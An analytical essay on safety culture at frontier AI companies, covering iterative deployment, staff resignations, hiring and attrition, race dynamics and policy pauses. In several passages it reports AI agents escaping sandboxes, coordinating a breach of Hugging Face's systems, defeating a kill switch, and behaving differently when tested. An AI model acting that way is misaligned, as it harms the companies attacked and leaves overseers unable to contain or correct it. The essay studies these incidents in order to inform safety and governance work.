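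Some evidence suggests that individual AI companies are not strongly insular. More than a thousand employees of competing developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", and many of them argue in public with critics and with each other. If these employees are insular, they are probably insular as an industry rather than as separate companies.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing models in steps and improving safeguards as problems appear. OpenAI has worked this way since at least 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest.

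The company's main argument is that small releases reveal problems that tests miss, because a few hundred testers can't anticipate what millions of users will try. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI wrote that it had worried about people using its models for political disinformation, but the actual misuse it found included things like spam for dubious medical products. A company that had kept its models in the laboratory would have kept preparing mainly for the wrong problem. Gradual release also gives schools, employers and legislators time to adjust, and a small failure with a weak model does less harm than a first failure with a strong one.

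These arguments are good only when failures are small and show up quickly, the company can undo them, and the lessons from one model apply to the next. The flattering update met most of these conditions. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI restored the old version, though some people had already acted on bad advice. An agent, which carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, is a harder case because it can break into someone else's system before anyone at the company notices.

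### Robinson's case against it

Robinson set out his objections in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay that The Atlantic published on 3 October 2026. He had worked at the company for three and a half years. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

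He accepts that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and he told his radio interviewer that the approach had worked well for chatbots. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that their scale "is growing as systems get more capable". At some point failures become too serious to be an acceptable way to learn, and the company needs "something much closer to perfection the first time", as *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him.

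The first half of this claim is hard to deny, since a method of finding and fixing failures will have failures. The dispute is over whether safeguards improve faster than the stakes rise. If a company cuts its serious failures from ten a year to two, but each does ten times as much damage, the total harm doubles. If each does only three times as much damage, the total falls by 40%. Robinson thinks the stakes at OpenAI are rising faster than its safeguards are improving, but nobody has good figures for either. An irreversible loss of control would also make this comparison irrelevant, because there would be no next version to improve.

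Robinson's main example is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when hundreds of them coordinated and got into Hugging Face's live systems. An outside investigation by METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), put the number at about 700 of some 1,200 agents. Asianet Newsable reports that Altman called the breach OpenAI's "most severe" incident to date. Robinson also cites a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*.

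The breach happened during a test, so it was not strictly a failure of iterative deployment, but in one respect that is worse for OpenAI's argument. Releasing a model in careful steps is useful only if the company controls when the model first interacts with the outside world. If an agent can break out of a test, the company may lose that control before it has released anything.

Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. In his example, an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly ticks the wrong box, but the system has other checks to catch the error. A company could apply this approach to containing agents by requiring two people to approve a test's network access and installing a shutdown system that doesn't depend on the software it is meant to stop.

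The nuclear comparison is less useful for alignment. Engineers know what a reactor meltdown is and roughly how one starts, whereas by Robinson's account the AI industry hasn't yet defined alignment. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* also reports his warning that models are getting better at recognising tests and may act differently once deployed. This weakens confidence in any safety case based on tests before launch, so someone at OpenAI could fairly use it to argue for watching models in real use. Robinson's answer is that companies should wait to build much more capable models until they have new science on how models behave unobserved.

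Aviation, one of the industries Robinson treats as a model, became safe partly through trial and error, by studying crashes that killed thousands of people. This was possible because people survived each crash to investigate it. The comparison therefore supports Robinson's argument only if AI failures could become too large to learn from. He believes they could, and many of the people who build AI models agree, but this is a forecast about future systems.

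### OpenAI's reply and what the essay can prove

OpenAI answered that it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that the company is working with more outside evaluators and improving its live monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. The pauses are real and are the strongest part of the reply. The claim that OpenAI can safely manage its models is harder to accept because its agents broke into another company less than three months earlier.

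The essay is one former employee's testimony, and it doesn't measure OpenAI's culture. Robinson was well placed to see what the company knew about a model at launch and how rushed its staff were. He is a weaker witness on whether a particular safeguard would have worked, because he was not a programmer and his job was to explain other people's technical work to outsiders. People who resign in protest are also more likely to publish essays than satisfied employees are.

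Robinson is more credible because he gave up a senior job and because he wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", which someone settling a score wouldn't usually write. His complaint also resembles that of Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work and resigned in May 2024, saying that safety culture and processes had taken second place to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Similar complaints from two senior people, made two years apart, are harder to dismiss than one, though Robinson had surely read Leike's.

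His account fits rewards and normalisation best of the four mechanisms. He describes a company that "sprints from one launch to the next", and a safety approach that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". That optimism looks like one of Schein's basic assumptions. Iterative deployment could easily strengthen it, because every problem the company fixes after a launch seems to confirm that it can fix the next one.

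OpenAI's conduct since July is mixed evidence on normalisation. Another model later got around restrictions on its internet access, so the first round of fixes did not prevent a related failure. But OpenAI paused training and shelved a model, whereas NASA kept waiving its own launch constraint. If OpenAI starts treating such escapes as routine and stops pausing for them, Vaughan's account will fit it much better.

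## How do hiring and departures change a company's culture?

A company's culture can also change when its members change. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 a year later, so by then more than half of its staff had joined within the past year. The mix of assumptions within a company changes as people join and leave. Selection and attrition is the process by which joining and leaving make an organisation's members more alike.

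### Schneider's model

The American psychologist Benjamin Schneider set out the standard account in a 1987 article, "The People Make the Place". In his view, an organisation is the way it is mainly because of the kinds of people in it. He thought his colleagues relied too much on situational factors, such as rules and pay, to explain how people behave at work.

Schneider's model has three steps. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them (attraction), the organisation picks the applicants who seem to suit it (selection), and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave (attrition). The members become more alike with each round, even if nobody plans it. The next applicants then see a more uniform organisation, so fit has a stronger effect on who applies. In *People Management in Work Organizations*, Schneider (2020) applies the idea to the merger of Chrysler and Mercedes, which he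 thinks failed because the two carmakers employed different kinds of people.

Schneider also warned that people who all suit one set of conditions do well until the conditions change, and then the organisation may have nobody who thinks differently enough to adapt. Billsberry and Vleugels, in *A Consolidation of Competing Logics on Selecting for Fit*, quote him as saying that such organisations may suffer "dry rot". An AI company might have this problem if it hires people who are good at fixing chatbots after launch, and then builds agents whose failures it can't fix afterwards.

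### What later studies found

The first test gave the model little support. Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988), in *Do People Make the Place?*, measured 14 psychological needs in university students, most of them close to graduating. They showed the students videotaped interviews with two invented employers, one that rewarded individual effort and one that rewarded collective effort, and asked them to accept a job at one. Students who chose different employers differed in only one of the 14 needs, the need for achievement.

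Later researchers compared employees across many organisations and generally found that colleagues resembled each other more than they resembled people elsewhere. But they took measurements at only one point in time, so they couldn't tell whether colleagues were becoming more alike. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (Oh, Han and colleagues, 2018) measured personality in several waves and found that colleagues did become more alike, to varying degrees. Selection did more than attraction or attrition to make members of an organisation alike, while attraction did the most to make organisations differ.

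*The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) used German data from 2005 to 2017 to study occupations rather than employers. People with similar personalities joined similar occupations, and those who were unlike others in their occupation were more likely to leave it. People who stayed in similar occupations also grew more alike. The work itself may therefore have changed people, so a uniform workforce doesn't prove selective hiring.

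These studies measured personality. Oh and colleagues found the strongest convergence in extraversion, which has no obvious connection to safety. The results don't establish that attitudes to risk follow the same pattern, though it is reasonable to expect that they do.

### A worked example

Suppose 30% of a firm's 1,000 staff are cautious, meaning they would delay a launch over an unexplained test result. In one year, 25% of the cautious staff leave, compared with 10% of the rest. The firm loses 75 cautious people and 70 others, leaving 855 people, 225 of them cautious. It also doubles in size to 2,000 that year by hiring 1,145 people. If 20% of the new hires (229) are cautious, the firm ends the year with 454 cautious people, or 22.7% of its staff.

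Fast hiring accounts for most of the fall in the cautious share of staff. Cautious people left at two and a half times the rate of everyone else, but if everyone had left at the same rate (14.5%, which gives the same total number of departures), the cautious share would still have fallen to 24.3%.

| Cautious share after one year, starting from 30% | Firm doubles to 2,000 | Firm stays at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
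| Cautious staff leave faster; 20% of hires are cautious | 22.7% | 25.4% |
| Everyone leaves at the same rate; 20% of hires are cautious | 24.3% | 28.6% |
| Cautious staff leave faster; 30% of hires are cautious | 28.4% | 26.9% |

Departures matter more in a firm that isn't growing, because it has only 145 places to fill. In the growing firm, the 75 cautious leavers might attract press coverage, but nobody would write about the 916 less cautious hires. The number of cautious staff also rises by half, from 300 to 454, so the firm could truthfully announce that it employs more of them than ever, even though they are a smaller minority in most meetings. About a third of the firm's hires would have to be cautious to keep the cautious share of staff at 30%.

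The example unrealistically treats everyone as equally influential. One head of research may affect the culture more than fifty new engineers. Newcomers may also become more or less cautious through working with their colleagues.

### Growth and recruitment at AI developers

Frontier developers have grown even faster than the invented firm. The LinkedIn figures that Andrew Trask used for "Pacing the Frontier" imply roughly 10,000 people at OpenAI and 5,400 at Anthropic in July 2026. At that size, the 770 people OpenAI employed in November 2023 would make up less than 8% of the company even if none had left. Most of its present culture must have come from people hired since, or from what the older staff taught them.

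What attracts people to a company can change as it grows. Miles Brundage, who joined OpenAI in 2018, wrote in 2019 that its non-profit status had been part of the appeal. Someone applying to OpenAI in 2026 sees a large business with a famous product and valuable shares. Anthropic still advertises caution. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, it recently said that it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Applicants can infer from such a statement what kind of colleagues to expect. But Anthropic's shares are valuable too, and an applicant who mainly wants them can easily learn to talk about safety.

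The professions a company recruits from also affect its culture. AI developers need machine-learning researchers and engineers, and in Pew's survey AI experts were four times as likely as the public to be more excited than concerned about AI. A company that recruits among such people gets a workforce more optimistic about AI than the public, even if it doesn't screen for values. Companies can fill safety jobs from the same professions. Two successive heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, were Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist at MIT, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a programmer who had moved into management. Such people understand the models, but someone who had run safety at an airline or a chemical plant would bring different ideas about when to stop. David Robinson, who came to OpenAI from outside the technology industry, shows what a different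 background can add.

Outsiders could judge much better how hiring and departures change a company's culture if companies published how many people join and leave each team every year. The best-known figure on the retention of safety staff comes from a former employee rather than a company.

### The 2024 estimate

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he resigned in April 2024. That August, he told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and only about 16 remained. He said the departures were uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up" as the company focused on products. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

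This count comes from one insider, who had left four months before he gave it. He decided who belonged to the 30, leaving out people who worked on the safety of existing models, and said he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. Still, Goldman names ten other people who had left, including OpenAI's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, so the estimate is unlikely to be wildly wrong.

Ordinary turnover doesn't easily explain such a loss. If a fifth of a technical team leaves in a normal year, 6 of the 30 would have left anyway, but about 14 left in less than a year. Departures also cluster, though, because people follow managers they like, and the two leaders of OpenAI's main long-term safety team both left in May. A fair comparison would need the exit rate among OpenAI's other researchers in the same months, which Kokotajlo didn't give. His figure is also old, and OpenAI is now several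 times larger, so the figure is a poor guide to its present safety staff.

Some people stop doing safety work without resigning. Candela took over Preparedness in July 2024, after OpenAI had moved Mądry to work on AI reasoning. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that by April 2025 Candela had left the role to become, in his words, an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare. OpenAI said he had been closely involved in preparing the new version of its safety framework and would probably keep some role in preparedness. Both men would count as retained in company-wide statistics, although the Preparedness team had lost two leaders in under a year.

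### Why four people resigned

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, after more than six years there. His last job was to advise the company on its readiness for AGI, and he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready. Obsolete reports that he left partly because of restrictions on what he could publish. He accepted that a company needs some restrictions, but he had come to find OpenAI's excessive and expected to achieve more outside. He also praised OpenAI as a place to work and urged his colleagues to speak up, so his departure doesn't imply that he thought OpenAI was worse than its rivals.

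Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI and Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic in the same week of February 2026. Hitzig objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Users had confided in it about their health and relationships, and she feared that a business built on what they had said would influence them in ways nobody yet understands. Scripps News quotes her as writing that the erosion of OpenAI's principles "may already be underway".

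Sharma's letter, besides its remark about values, warned that "the world is in peril", but the published extracts don't accuse Anthropic of anything specific.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew by far the most attention. He was not on the safety staff. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic making models more capable through pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and racing towards AI that improves itself. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach had shaken him a few days earlier, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

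Coxon was more measured in an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected the pressure to do so to grow, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His testimony about Anthropic is therefore mainly a prediction, and it rests on only four months there.

He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. He still holds shares in OpenAI, a direct competitor, but they probably don't explain what he said, since he attacked both companies and wants both to slow down.

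Only some of the four worked on safety, and their complaints differed. Brundage and Hitzig objected to particular policies at OpenAI, while Coxon objected to the AI race as a whole. He had already moved to a more careful company, and that did not resolve his objection.

### Where the leavers go

When someone leaves a developer over safety and joins or starts a rival, the move can affect the culture of both companies. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, citing concerns about its governance, and founded Anthropic, which presents itself as the more careful of the two. In 2024, John Schulman and Jan Leike, two of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers, also moved to Anthropic. Schulman then left for Thinking Machines, a start-up run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, went there as well.

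Coxon's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic fits this pattern. In his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger to civilisation. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well. One person's impression can't establish that the companies differ in this way, but few people have worked at both and can compare them.

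Whether this sorting makes the world safer depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose 40 cautious people leave one developer for another. The industry still employs as many cautious people as before, but they are now concentrated in one place. If they do better research together and other developers copy their methods, everyone may benefit. But if one careless developer can cause a disaster on its own, the loss at the first company may matter more than the gain at the second.

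A careful company can also speed up the AI race. When Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI, they created another frontier developer for it to compete with. Coxon reported that Anthropic's staff kept building dangerous systems because they believed nobody else would do it responsibly. He told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. On his account, people's choices about where to work had left Anthropic with a workforce that feared AI more than OpenAI's did, and that fear had become a reason to build it faster.

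Other employees who leave stop building models altogether. Brundage went into policy research and has since co-written proposals for outside audits of AI companies. A former insider who knows what to ask for may do more good as an auditor than as one cautious employee among thousands, if companies give auditors access.

### What a resignation can prove

A growing company will produce more public resignations even if its culture stays the same. Suppose that a tenth of a company's staff leave each year and that one leaver in 300 publishes a protest. A company of 770 would then produce about one protest every four years, and a company of 10,000 about three a year. The number of resignation letters is therefore poor evidence of decline, and their content matters more. A letter that describes a particular decision is more useful as evidence than a general warning that the world is in danger, because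 it gives outsiders something to check.

Vesting schedules also affect when people leave. At Anthropic, shares start to vest after six months, so an unhappy employee has a strong reason to stay at least that long. Large holdings that vest over years could keep dissenters much longer. This works against Schneider's third step, in which people who don't fit leave. A low exit rate may therefore mean that staff are content or that they would lose too much money by leaving.

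Some employees who stay and say nothing agree with the company, and others keep quiet to protect their careers. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, one of them, Tomek Korbak, told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns. OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for mishandling sensitive information. People who leave can have similar reasons to keep quiet, since OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

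But some people who are worried about AI's dangers stay and say so openly. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger. Stanciuc reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

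Hubinger and Coxon seem to have agreed about the risk and disagreed about what to do. If the same is true of many of their colleagues, resignations are better evidence of how people judge the company's strategy than of how worried they are. To learn more, a researcher would need exit interviews with everyone who left in a given year, including those who left without public comment, and an anonymous survey of those who stayed. The researcher would also need the same data for teams that don't work on safety.

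### Hiring for shared values

A company that wants to protect a safety mission has a good reason to hire people who share it, because rules can't cover every case. An engineer who cares about safety will report a strange test result that no procedure mentions. Employees who share their employer's values also seem more inclined to stay. *Person-organization fit and turnover intention*, a survey of Polish workers, found that such employees were less likely to intend to leave, partly because they saw more meaning in their work, though it didn't measure actual departures. The link between shared values and meaning was stronger where employers encouraged staff to settle ethical questions by their own standards, which suggests that shared values and independent judgement can go together.

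People hired for shared values may also share blind spots. Kokotajlo warned Goldman about this. He thought that the majority view at a company shapes what counts as reasonable there, and that incentives push the majority to believe humanity benefits if their company wins the race to AGI. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, review evidence that workforce diversity can increase conflict and turnover, but is also associated with more innovation and better strategic decisions. For a company deciding whether a model is safe to release, better decisions seem worth some extra conflict.

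Billsberry and Vleugels argue that employers confuse two kinds of fit. An applicant can fit the organisation's aims and methods, or can simply resemble the people who already work there. Interviewers often mean to test the first kind but instead judge applicants on their hobbies, their background and whether they would be enjoyable company. Billsberry and Vleugels recommend that employers name the few values that matter, assess them in a standard way, and leave getting along with colleagues until after the person has started.

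An AI company following this advice would still have to choose its few values carefully. Hiring people who will delay a launch when a test result is unexplained directly protects a safety mission. The belief that the world is better off with this company at the frontier is an opinion about strategy, and a company that hires for it screens out the people most likely to notice if it stops being true. An interviewer asking about "the mission" can easily confuse the value with the opinion, especially if they hold both.

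Anthropic appears to tolerate a good deal of open worry, judging from Hubinger's post and the blunt comments some staff left under "Pacing the Frontier". But most of this is about AI in general, a worry the company's leaders share. An employee who argues that Anthropic itself should stop training frontier models would test that tolerance more. If the company hires people who hold that view and promotes them as often as their colleagues, it is probably not using shared values to screen out dissent.

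## Are the companies' claims of necessity sound?

Jacob Coxon says Anthropic's staff keep building systems they consider dangerous because they believe nobody else would do it responsibly. This is a necessity claim, a company's statement that its mission, competition, security or survival leaves it no workable alternative to a disputed practice. Such claims can be true, but they are also convenient for a company because people are less likely to blame it for a practice they think it couldn't avoid.

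### Huntington's distinction

Armies made necessity claims long before AI companies did. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote that two pressures shape a country's armed forces. The functional imperative comes from threats to the country's security and covers whatever an army needs to fight well, such as obedience. The societal imperative comes from the beliefs and institutions of the society the army defends. An army might lose wars if it reflected only its society's values, or endanger that society if it were built only for fighting. Huntington wanted officers to run military matters as a self-governing profession, under elected leaders who decide what the army is for.

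Critics replied that an army often decides for itself what it needs. It can then mistake a habit for a need. In the 1940s, US Army leaders defended racial segregation as necessary for military efficiency. President Truman ordered equal treatment in 1948, but the Army moved slowly until the Korean War, when commanders short of men put Black soldiers into white units. The mixed units fought well, and the Army's own researchers found no loss of efficiency.

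The sociologist Morris Janowitz thought the military would adapt too slowly without outside intervention. The political scientist Risa Brooks thinks relations between officers and politicians are worst when the two groups want different things and the officers have more power. Both arguments apply at least as strongly to AI companies, because an army serves a government that can replace its generals, whereas a frontier developer chose its own mission.

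### A four-part test

Outsiders can test any claim of necessity by asking whether the aim is legitimate, whether the practice serves it, whether there is a less harmful alternative, and who judges the answers. Segregation in the Army had a legitimate aim, winning wars, but it didn't serve that aim, and for years the Army itself judged whether it was necessary.

US employment law has a similar test, called business necessity. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. The Supreme Court ruled that an employer must show that such requirements relate to the job. Duke Power couldn't show this, partly because people who got those jobs before the requirements existed were doing them well.

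Congress wrote the test into law in 1991. Once workers show that a practice harms one group more than others, the employer must prove that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The workers can still win if they identify a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

Anyone who claims necessity under this law therefore has to prove it to a court, whereas a frontier developer that says it must train its next model immediately usually has to convince only its own managers.

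### Does competition force speed?

Anthropic has made this claim about as explicitly as anyone. In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it warns that a developer that slowed down alone could lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit", as Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

A simple game shows the reasoning. Two firms each decide whether to keep developing more capable models or pause. In each cell, the first number is firm A's payoff and the second is firm B's, and higher is better.

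| | B continues | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| A continues | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| A pauses | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing. If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both continue and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

The game supports the companies' claim only in part. A firm that pauses alone does worse, but it still gets a payoff of 1, which need not mean bankruptcy. When companies say that competition forces them to continue, they often mean that pausing would be expensive. The table also shows payoffs only for the two firms. Continuing can be a firm's best reply and still be indefensible if it exposes the public to a serious risk.

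The answer also changes if one firm is ahead. Suppose A leads by several months and would get 2.5 from pausing alone, because it would keep some of its lead and gain its customers' trust. A still does better to continue if B pauses (4 against 3), but it now does better to pause if B continues (2.5 against 2). B will continue whatever A does, so A does better to pause. B then gets 4, so it has no reason to accept a joint pause that would give it 3.

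A law that penalized continuing could change both firms' incentives. With a penalty of 1.5, a firm that continued would get 0.5 if its rival continued and 2.5 if its rival paused. If it paused instead, it would get 1 and 3 in those two cases. Any penalty above 1 would make pausing the better choice for a firm, whatever its rival did.

Repetition can also help. Suppose the firms face the same choice every few months, and each promises to pause for as long as the other does. A firm that breaks the promise gains 1 point immediately (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 point in every later round (2 instead of 3). If each round is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least 1 when *d* is at least one half. The promise can therefore hold between firms that care enough about the future, provided each can see whether the other has paused, which at present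 they mostly can't. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, complains that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

### Anthropic's policy rewrite

Anthropic's original 2023 policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A footnote allowed an exception, though many people took the promise as unconditional. Williams and Freund explain that the exception originally covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version was much looser, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds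 without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards whatever its rivals did. It moved stronger safeguards, including security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It would adopt them if other companies did or if it had a clear lead. In the game, this means pausing if B pauses or if pausing alone is worth 2.5.

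Anthropic also argued that the old policy had discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote that he expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy. Readers who discussed the piece on the forum LessWrong disagreed about what the company had promised. One thought it would be odd to read "if needed, we will delay" as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

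Keeping a careful company at the frontier is a legitimate aim for the rewrite, but whether it reduces risk depends on whether a careful leader makes its rivals more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says it does. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is his own recollection. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that recruits may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. He also objects that a company racing to stay in front pushes its rivals to go faster.

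Anthropic's claim that the rewrite was necessary is weaker when the alternatives are considered. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the launch of models above a certain capability. Neither would burden the company much, so competition doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

Anthropic also remained the main judge of its own conduct. The new policy added regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, but Anthropic sets the goals, assesses its progress and decides what to redact. In April 2026 it gave up a little of this power by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of the reports (Anthropic 2026, log of policy versions). The Trust is independent of shareholders and helps choose the company's directors.

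Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer it to a promise they doubted Anthropic would keep. Their reasoning is a good argument for being candid about the escape clause, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic had to give up the pause commitment. In the next version of the policy, Anthropic said explicitly that it remained free to pause.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

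OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

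These conditions make the clause much better than simple permission to copy rivals. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and one careless company is enough to trigger the clause. If several developers had such clauses, each could lower its safeguards in response to the others, always staying slightly stricter than the worst.

The condition about overall risk also depends on the kind of danger. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, a second unguarded model may add little. But a second model can add much more to the risk of losing control. If each of two models independently has a 5% chance of escaping and causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 9.75% (1 − 0.95²). OpenAI could truthfully say that its model was no more dangerous than the rival's and still nearly double the risk by adding it.

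### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down because AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, and he wanted every developer to act as if the breach had happened to it.

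He proposed three steps. First, each developer would permanently give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, working access similar to an employee's so that they could check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second needs government help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law.

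Other executives, including Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, supported Amodei's proposal. At a staff meeting, Sam Altman had already discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). He now agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call but expected research to continue, with companies withholding some new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

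This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In the two-firm game, both firms sincerely prefer a joint pause, and both continue anyway.

### What the 2026 pauses prove

The companies' conduct is more informative. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that part of this training stopped for two weeks. In September the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links this second pause to several security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

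Anthropic's delay was different because, by Amodei's account, no incident caused it. On 30 November he announced that pretraining of the next generation of models would start in January 2027 instead of November, or later if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

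Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, six weeks would use up almost half of it. However, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which would recover some of the lost time.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. In October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, so the November announcement was only partly new. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The blogger still believes that Anthropic delayed something,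 because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, but outsiders can't tell how much the delay set the company back.

Both companies stopped important work without waiting for their rivals to stop, which refutes the strongest form of the competition claim. The pauses are much weaker evidence that a company could stop for a year, because the known ones lasted only weeks. OpenAI's pauses also came after things had gone wrong, and a company that stops after an embarrassing failure may not stop when a tester warns it. Anthropic's delay is therefore better evidence that a developer can slow down in time.

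In his November essay, Amodei also asked for laws that would bind his rivals. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the authorities could block training or deployment that failed safety standards. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait in the meantime. Hours after the essay, OpenAI proposed shared standards so that companies wouldn't suffer for being more cautious. Both proposals follow from the game, in which a strong enough penalty makes pausing each firm's best reply. They also make the competition claim easier to check, because a company that believes only its rivals prevent it from slowing down should support a law that slows everyone, even when the law is inconvenient for it.

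### Does security require secrecy?

When Anthropic described its planned safeguards in October 2024, it cited "the imperative to protect sensitive security details". The aim is legitimate, since attackers could use such details. But the same document described more than a dozen kinds of protection, from fake model weights that lure intruders to searches of its offices for listening devices. A company can evidently tell the public a good deal about its security without helping attackers much.

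Secrecy is harder to justify for other information. Publishing how many people work on safety, or who can refuse a launch, wouldn't help anyone steal a model. A company can show sensitive details to evaluators in confidence. thezvi reports that developers have given evaluators some access, but less than employees have, partly to protect intellectual property. Keeping research methods from competitors is a normal commercial aim, but the public has less reason to accept secrecy for that purpose than for keeping weights from criminals. A company that defends both as "security" makes its commercial secrecy seem more justified than it is.

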